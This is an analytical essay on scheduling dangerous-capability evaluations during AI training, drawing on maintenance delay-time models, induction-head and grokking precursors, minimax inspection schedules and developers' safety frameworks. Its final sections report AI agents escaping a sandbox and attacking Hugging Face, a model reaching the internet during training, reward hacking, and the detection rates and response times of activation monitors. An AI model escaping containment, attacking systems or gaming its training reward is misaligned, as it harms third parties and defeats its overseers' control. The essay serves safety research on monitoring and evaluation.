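While a model's scores on a dangerous task stay near zero, they don't indicate when the capability will emerge. Something inside the model may change before the scores rise, as a bearing vibrates before it seizes. Engineers call the search for such signs condition monitoring, and they have modeled how much warning a sign gives.

### Defects that come before failures

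Christer proposed the delay-time model for buildings in 1976, and Christer and Waller (1984) extended it to industrial plant in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*. In this model, a part works normally until it develops a defect that an inspection could find, and the delay time is the period from then until the part fails. Barlow and Proschan's inspection problem has no stage between normal working and failure, so an inspection can only find a failure that has already happened.

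Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* uses a car exhaust to show that the delay time depends on who is looking. A mechanic could see a corroding bracket weeks or months before the exhaust falls off, but the driver would get almost no warning. If the bolts are loose, vibration may warn the driver days or weeks ahead.

Wang also describes a hospital with 105 infusion pumps, where the average delay time was 57 days. The fitted model assumes that a pump can fail only after it develops a defect, and then fails at a constant rate β of 1/57 per day. As in the earlier example of hidden states, the hazard is β times the probability, given the inspector's measurements, that a defect is present.

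With the fitted values, a year-old pump that has just passed a perfect inspection has a 1.3% chance of failing in the next 30 days, compared with 41% for a pump of the same age with a known, unrepaired defect.

The hospital inspected its pumps every six months. If defects are equally likely to appear at any point between inspections, about 70% of them would cause a failure before the next inspection. Monthly inspections would reduce this to 22%. Wang found that an interval of about 30 days was best, although the result depended heavily on a rough estimate of what a failure cost.

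### How a model learns to copy

The best-studied AI counterpart is a harmless ability to continue patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to particular attention heads. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed "Ada" the first time and makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction.

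This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first labels each token with the one before it, so "Lovelace" is labeled "Ada". The induction head then searches for that label. The formation of the previous-token head is therefore a precursor, a measurable change that comes before the ability.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the training loss showed only a small bump. The researchers also built the previous-token step into some models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that one-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner. This is evidence that the previous-token step helps cause the ability to emerge.

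A developer can predict roughly when induction heads will form without looking inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens needed is about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives 46 million tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't predict differences between random seeds.

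### Howe's forecasts

In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict those differences. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated sequences, changing only the random seed. Howe counted a model as having the ability once its copying score reached a fixed level at two evaluations in a row, which happened after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The warning came when a score for the previous-token head passed 0.10.

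Warnings appeared in almost the same order as the runs gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A threshold on ordinary training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in one case it was crossed 25 steps after the ability appeared. A high rank correlation can therefore come from a signal that only detects the change as it happens.

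Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning, and the other 15 all gained the ability within it. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. The ability emerged within the forecast interval in all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

The lead time between the warning and the ability did not stay fixed when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the learning rate multiplied it by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. The ratio between the warning time and the time the ability emerged was more stable. Across 80 runs, the median warning came 84.3% of the way to the ability, so the ability emerged at about 1.19 times the warning time. Howe noticed this pattern after the fact, then tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. In all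 five, the ability emerged between 1.11 and 1.36 times the warning time, as predicted.

For a warning at step 5,500, that range extends from about step 6,100 to step 7,480, nearly as wide as the whole range of the original 30 runs. The proportional rule is therefore most useful for settings that a developer hasn't tried before. Five successes in five tests are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rule that works only 55% of the time.

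If a dangerous capability followed the same rule, the lead would be about a quarter-doubling of compute, which is also the gap between checkpoints in the example run. For a capability that crossed the threshold on day 140, the sign would appear on about day 118. A developer who checked only at scheduled checkpoints would lose half of that lead on average. But measuring an attention head needs no fine-tuning or human participants, so the developer could do it much more often than a full evaluation.

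### False alarms

A warning sign is little use if it also appears in runs that never gain the ability. To measure how often this happens, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, and five had only one layer. The previous-token warning appeared in none of them.

Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the first ten runs anyway, but it didn't, because the model had no other use for it in that language. Howe then designed a harder language in which knowing the previous token helped with ordinary prediction. In ten runs where the model again could not learn to copy, the simple warning gave ten false alarms. Ordinary text is probably more like the harder language, because earlier words nearly always help to predict the next one.

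Howe addressed this by requiring both the previous-token head and an early, gradual improvement in copying to appear at the same evaluation. This warning gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that could learn to copy, the warnings came in the same order as the runs learned to copy, a median of 1,900 steps beforehand.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when the event is rare. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per doubling, which gives a 5% chance of a crossing in the next half-doubling, and a warning precedes every crossing. The table shows what a warning would then imply. Howe measured false alarms per run, so applying the rates to a half-doubling is approximate.

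| False-alarm rate | Basis for the rate | Chance of a crossing after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Howe's maximum for choosing a warning rule | 51% |
| 9% | 95% upper limit after no false alarms in 33 blocked runs | 37% |
| 26% | 95% upper limit after none in the 10 harder-language runs | 17% |
| 100% | The simple warning in the harder language | 5% |

Seeing no warning sign during training is reassuring only if the capability rarely emerges without one. The same reasoning applies to an evaluation that doesn't find the capability, which is reassuring only if the evaluation rarely misses it when it is present.

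### Earlier signs of grokking

Much of the earlier work on warning signs concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Barez and colleagues describe how Neel Nanda and others worked out the algorithm that a small network had learned for modular arithmetic, then created progress measures to track how far the relevant circuit had formed. These measures rose steadily while the network's accuracy on new examples remained near chance.

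The researchers knew what to measure only after studying the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective in this way. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they too depended on earlier research into how finished models copy.

Spectral measures don't require researchers to know the circuit. They describe how a network's internal activity, or its weights, spread across different directions. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use

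H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k) / ln d

where d is the number of directions and p(k) is the share of the variation along direction k. H is 1 if the variation is evenly spread and 0 if it all lies along one direction. In ten out of ten seeds, H fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps.

However, H also fell in networks of a simpler design that never generalised, so it can give false alarms. The critical value changed to 0.655 for another task. Truong and colleagues also used H to forecast the remaining time, with an average lead of 12,370 steps, but the 95% interval was plus or minus 6,000 steps.

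A spectral sign can even appear after the change it is meant to predict. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how strongly the path of a network's weights followed a single direction. This concentration fell before grokking on two kinds of task but after it on a third. Xu got better warning from the difference between the weights produced by updating a network on two batches of data in one order and in the reverse order. This difference rose before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked on the two tasks new to the study. At slow learning rates, it rose only 3% to 10% of the way through the wait for grokking. A developer would therefore know early that a change might come, but would need a further formula to estimate when.

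Signals can also change for reasons unrelated to a new ability. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), the main spectral gap in a 124-million-parameter model moved after researchers switched the training text. In Howe's study of 466 grokking runs, one spectral probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it gave false alarms and turned out to detect mostly the experimenter's changes to training.

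Howe also tried the overall size of the weights, a common measure in research on grokking. It gave useful warnings in ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero when Howe controlled the size of the weights directly. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes another measure, says that weight size often changes only when the model generalises or afterwards. A developer who tests a warning sign on one training recipe therefore can't assume it will work on another.

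### Is there a precursor for a dangerous capability?

Howe's study covers one harmless ability in very small models. Howe is the sole author and ran everything on a single consumer graphics card, and no outside replication appears to have been published. Checkpoints from larger public models lend the study some support. In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, Howe found that the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy. The timing is much less certain, because OLMo-2 had the head but not the ability after 1 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint Howe reports, at 21 billion, had both.

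Howe lists four obstacles to using the method on a frontier model:

- Most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.
- A frontier developer has only one run of each kind, and no matching runs in which the capability can't form.
- A change of recipe can alter the lead time, so the developer must test the warning again.
- Nobody knows why the warning comes about 84% of the way to the ability, or whether the figure would be the same for other abilities and model designs.

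The first is the most serious. Barez and colleagues give further examples of internal changes that precede an ability, but the abilities are recalling facts and learning grammar. They also describe forecasts of harmful tendencies, including a method that predicts reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. The method ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't about 82% of the time. This could help a developer monitor post-training, but it predicts how a model behaves, not whether it could, for example, help build a weapon.

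A dangerous capability may also lack a single precursor. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that even induction heads depend on three interacting subcircuits. Breaking into a well-defended network requires many more skills, and the last one to develop might differ between runs.

For now, milder capabilities may be the most practical warning signs. In the delay-time model, reaching OpenAI's High threshold would count as the defect and reaching Critical as the failure. Based on OpenAI's declarations, the delay in cyber would be about seven months. OpenAI has not declared Critical in biology, which could mean either a longer delay or a false alarm.

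Developers could start measuring false alarms before any model has the dangerous capability. Barez and colleagues describe a project called Deep Ignorance, which removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. If a proposed warning sign appeared in models like these, it would be a poor predictor of the capability they lack. But measuring how far in advance a sign appears requires at least some runs that do gain the capability, and no such runs exist for the most severe capabilities.

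## How should evaluations be scheduled when the estimates disagree?

The methods so far give hazard estimates for the example run that differ by a factor of ten or more, and no signal inside the run can yet show which is right. The developer still has to decide when to test. Engineers who inspected stored goods and standby equipment had the same problem in the early 1960s, and some of their schedules need little or no information about the hazard.

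### A schedule with no hazard estimate

*Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963) explains that the minimax schedule Derman proposed in 1961 minimises the largest expected cost that any failure distribution could produce.

Keep the earlier costs, with c1 = 1 for each check and c2 = 200 for each doubling of unnoticed training, and let the last of n checks fall at the end of the run. The most expensive moment for a crossing is just after a check, because the model then trains through the whole of the next gap before anyone notices. If g(k) is the gap before the kth check, a crossing at the start of that gap costs

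c1 k + c2 g(k)

If this cost were higher for one gap than for the others, the developer could lower the maximum by shortening that gap and lengthening the rest. The best schedule therefore gives every gap the same worst-case cost, V. Setting the costs of neighbouring gaps equal gives

g(k+1) = g(k) − c1/c2

Each gap is 0.005 doublings shorter than the one before. A developer who detects a crossing late has already paid for more checks, so it must lose less through delay. The gaps must add up to the length of the run, T = 4, which gives

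V = c2 T/n + c1 (n + 1)/2 = 800/n + (n + 1)/2

This is lowest at n = √(2 c2 T/c1) = 40, where V is 40.5. The first gap is (40.5 − 1)/200, or just under 0.2 doublings, and the last is 0.0025. If the model never crosses, the total is 40, all from the checks. With evenly spaced checks, the worst case is n + 800/n, which is lowest at 28 checks, where it is 56.6. The example run's quarter-doubling schedule has a worst case of 66.

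A developer who follows the minimax schedule tests as if a crossing were certain to happen during the run and equally likely at every point. Under that assumption, the formula that Barlow and his colleagues found for a known distribution gives exactly the same shrinking gaps. The table uses the same approximation as the square-root rule to show the average cost over the run if the hazard is actually constant.

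| True hazard per doubling | Best schedule for that hazard | Every quarter-doubling | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 26 | 31 |
| 1 | 20 | 28 | 23 |

The minimax schedule protects well against a high hazard but costs ten times the minimum when the hazard is very low. It also still depends heavily on c2, the harm from a doubling of unnoticed training. If c2 were 100 times as large, the schedule would have 400 checks instead of 40.

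The timing is impractical for slow tests. In a 160-day run, the first gap between checks lasts about a day and a half, and the last lasts under seven hours. Ten of the 40 checks fall in the final quarter-doubling only because the run is about to end. If the developer then extended the run by two doublings, the next gap would jump to 0.14 doublings, even though the model had not changed.

*Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) uses Keller's continuous approximation to derive minimax schedules for inspections that take time or can miss a failure. If each evaluation detects the capability 60% of the time and misses are independent, a similar calculation gives about 52 checks. If every test has the same blind spot, the total loss from an early crossing is 840 (40 checks and four doublings of delay), and the minimax guarantee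 of 40.5 no longer holds.

The guarantee is also more pessimistic than it needs to be, because it assumes the crossing comes just after a check. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* treats a similar problem as a game in which an inspector with a fixed number of checks chooses their times at random. A developer can randomise too, because training doesn't respond to the test schedule. If the developer shifts the whole schedule by a random fraction of the gap between checks, a crossing goes unnoticed for half a gap on average, whenever it happens. This lowers the worst expected cost to about 29, with 28 checks.

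### Adding one probability

Roeloffs assumed that the engineer knows one percentile of the failure distribution, such as the time by which a quarter of units fail. The simplest version for a training run uses the probability p that the model crosses before the run ends. The worst expected cost is then

p [c2 T/n + c1 (n + 1)/2] + (1 − p) c1 n

For p = 25%, this is lowest, at 26.6, with 15 checks whose gaps shrink from 0.30 to 0.23 doublings. That is almost the quarter-doubling schedule. Including a single probability reduces the number of checks from 40 to 15, because the developer no longer plans as if a crossing were certain.

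The method fails if that probability is badly wrong. A developer who puts it at 1% would run only three checks. If the true figure were 25%, the worst expected cost would be 69, or 2.6 times what it could have been.

Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, added the assumption that the hazard never falls. With only the 25% figure, the probability that the capability emerges in the first doubling could be as high as 25%. Under this assumption, it is at most 7%. The assumption is reasonable for a skill that improves steadily, but not for one that fluctuates.

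### Combining several estimates

A developer with several estimates could average them. An example is averaging the two models that give a 25% chance of a crossing during the run, one with a constant hazard and the other with a crossing expected at about five doublings. If the models have equal weights at the start, the developer would run 1.9 checks per doubling at first and 4.2 at the end, or about ten in total. If the first three doublings pass without a crossing, the averaged chance of one in the last doubling is 13%, between the 7% and 18% that the models give separately.

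Averaging the estimates requires a weight for each model, and the weights may be as hard to justify as the hazard estimate itself. Averaging also can't correct an omission that all the models share, such as a new post-training method.

A developer who plans for the highest credible hazard doesn't have to weight the estimates. If the credible range runs from 0.0025 to 0.25, this developer checks five times per doubling, which costs about 4 more per doubling than the best schedule if the lowest figure is right. A developer who wants to limit the extra cost whichever end of the range is right would check 2.75 times per doubling, which costs at most 1.8 more per doubling than the best schedule for either end. However, it is hard to decide which estimates are credible. A developer who planned for an outlier like the one on the nuclear panel, 100 times above the rest, would run ten times as many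 checks.

The developer can also start from a rough estimate and re-plan after each result. *Optimal Scheduling of Replacement and Inspection* covers periodic inspection when engineers know the form of the failure distribution but not its rate. If the developer starts with an average hazard of 0.1 per doubling and the constrained noninformative prior, each clean checkpoint lowers the estimate, so the gap between checks grows from 0.32 doublings at the start of the run to 0.42 at the end.

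A developer who assumes a constant hazard and re-plans after each clean check will test less often as the model becomes more capable, which is the opposite of what minimax recommends. This is dangerous for a skill that develops gradually, and a clean record can't support the constant-hazard assumption. Re-planning works better once test scores have started to rise, because the scores then show how far away the threshold is. The minimax schedule doesn't need revising after a clean check, because the remaining checks are already the minimax schedule for the rest of the run.

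| Method | What the developer must supply | Checks in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Costs and the length of the run | 40 |
| Minimax with one percentile | The chance of a crossing during the run (25%) | 15 |
| Averaging | Several hazard models and their weights | 10 |
| Highest credible hazard | An upper limit (0.25 per doubling) | 20 |
| Re-planning after clean results | A prior and the shape of the hazard | 11 |

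Apart from pure minimax, the methods differ by only a factor of two, despite very different assumptions. The 16 checks in the example run are a sensible compromise. The developer should add checks when scores rise or the training recipe changes, and should not lengthen the gaps between them merely because no check has found the capability yet.

### Safety buffers

The developer can also set a warning threshold below the dangerous one and add safeguards when a model reaches it. The developer then has to estimate how quickly a model could advance from the warning threshold to the dangerous one, rather than the hazard. The thresholds must be far enough apart that this advance takes longer than the gap between tests plus the time the developer needs to respond.

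Suppose the developer tests every quarter-doubling and needs another quarter-doubling to confirm the result and install safeguards. The buffer between the warning threshold and the dangerous one must then be at least half a doubling. If the buffer is one doubling on average, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, there is a 16% chance that it will be too short. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average buffer of 1.3 doublings. On a test where scores rise by seven points per doubling, the warning threshold should then be about nine points below the dangerous one.

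Longer test intervals require much larger buffers. A developer who tested only after each fourfold rise in compute, with the same response time, would need a buffer of 2.25 doublings, almost a fivefold rise, before allowing for any uncertainty. Response time also takes up more of the buffer early in a run, because compute doubles faster then. In the 160-day example, the first half-doubling takes four days and the last takes 47.

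A buffer fails when a skill emerges in one jump, because the model can pass both thresholds between two tests. It also fails if the warning test saturates or measures a skill that the dangerous capability doesn't need. Some models will reach the warning threshold but never cross the dangerous one, so the developer will sometimes pay for safeguards early.

METR's template for companies behind the frontier includes "pre-hazard thresholds" of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies safety margins less formally, and gives the company's precautionary declarations as an example. Safety margins protect against a weak test, but they can't help if the next test comes too late.

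### The intervals developers chose

METR found that safety policies typically call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. A few early policies set specific intervals. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's first draft framework required them at least once per doubling of effective compute, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*.

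Neither company appears to have derived its interval from a hazard estimate. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, written outside both companies, comes closest to offering an argument. It notes that in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It reasons that another change could alter a model's risks within a threefold increase or less, so Anthropic's interval might be unsafe and OpenAI's might be wiser.

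The argument depends on the width of a jump, and the arithmetic supports it. A threefold rise is 1.6 doublings, so if developers test at every doubling, at least one test must fall during the change. If they test every two doublings, there is a 21% chance that none will, and they would go straight from testing a model without the ability to testing one that has it in full. But one example, from a harmless ability, is weak evidence of how often such jumps occur.

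Under the square-root rule, a two-doubling interval is best when the hazard times c2 equals half the cost of an evaluation. If the hazard is 0.1 per doubling, a developer who chooses that interval is acting as if a doubling of unnoticed training past the threshold does only as much harm as five evaluations cost. A large safety buffer could justify such a long interval, but the justification would then depend on the buffer. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) made the related criticism, mainly of Anthropic's first policy, that companies set specific quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification.

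In its 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said that capability can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. This is a reason to distrust any trigger based on scale. Effective compute is meant to include such improvements, but the developer can measure them only after seeing what they do.

Recent rules rely more on judgement and the calendar. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026. If effective compute doubles four to eight times a year, as assumed earlier, six months covers two to four doublings, which could be the whole example run. The company also tests individual models before release. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that when a Google DeepMind model reaches an "alert threshold", the company's governance bodies must review and approve a response plan. Such a threshold provides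 a buffer only if it is far enough below the dangerous level.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, requires evaluations before deployment. It also requires a decision every six months on whether to update the safety report for the most capable models. OpenAI can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. The company may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed.

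The last trigger works for gradual changes and known changes to the training recipe, but not for a sudden, hidden change, because nobody would have reason to believe the risks had changed until the test was run. The framework gives neither a compute interval for tests during training nor a forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier, so an outsider can't compare the timing of its tests with any estimate of the hazard.

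### OpenAI's staged approvals

OpenAI changed its approach to training in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

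Smaller runs can show whether a monitor works or a sandbox leaks. Like the small-model tests described earlier, they provide less evidence about whether the large run will produce a new capability.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities appear at each level of capability.

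Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a colleague writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run, according to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Discovering a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, triggers plans to pause all affected runs. The rules cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

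thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list a large improvement but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. The blogger also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if safeguards stop it. This matters for estimating a hazard, because near misses are much more common than disasters and so provide more data.

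The evidence for a safety case can change quickly. OpenAI halted frontier training in September after a model reached the internet, and restarted it on 1 October with more safeguards, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

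By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move to the next of three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). All training happens in the research stage, so these reviews don't determine how often to test during a run. The September documentation can fill that gap, but the protection depends on how much training one approval covers. In the earlier example of a run that ends with reinforcement learning, the compute used for that phase doubles more than six times, and a single approval for the whole phase would allow all of this without another review.

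The US government's voluntary guidance leaves the same question open. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October 2026 three agencies advised developers to start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Those leaders would still need some estimate of that risk.

### Continuous monitoring

OpenAI now also monitors models throughout reinforcement learning. According to its August post, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token the model generates and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

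Early results are encouraging. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the September incident, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes. The replay is weaker evidence than the September incident because OpenAI built the system after studying the replayed attack.

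In the example run, the final gap between scheduled checkpoints lasts 25 days, whereas a monitor could respond within an hour. The scheduled evaluations are still needed because they are designed to bring out abilities the model may never have used, which a monitor for harmful behaviour would miss. For example, a model that learns to write software may also become able to help with a biological weapon, and nothing in its training tasks would prompt it to show this.

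The difference depends on how often training leads the model to use the ability. Suppose a phase has 100,000 training episodes and the monitor catches 90% of the episodes in which the model uses it. The monitor will almost certainly detect the ability if the model uses it in one episode in 10,000, but the chance of detection falls to about 0.9% if the rate is one in ten million. Monitoring is therefore most informative for cyber skills, which agents often have a chance to use during training, and least informative for abilities the model uses only when asked. It also provides no warning during pretraining, when the model takes no actions.

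Monitoring can still justify fewer evaluations if it reduces the harm from a late one. If it prevented three quarters of that harm, c2 would fall from 200 to 50 per doubling, and the square-root rule would halve the number of evaluations. But monitoring reduces only the harm the model causes while OpenAI is watching it. If the main danger is that thieves copy a checkpoint and use it elsewhere, c2 and the schedule stay the same.
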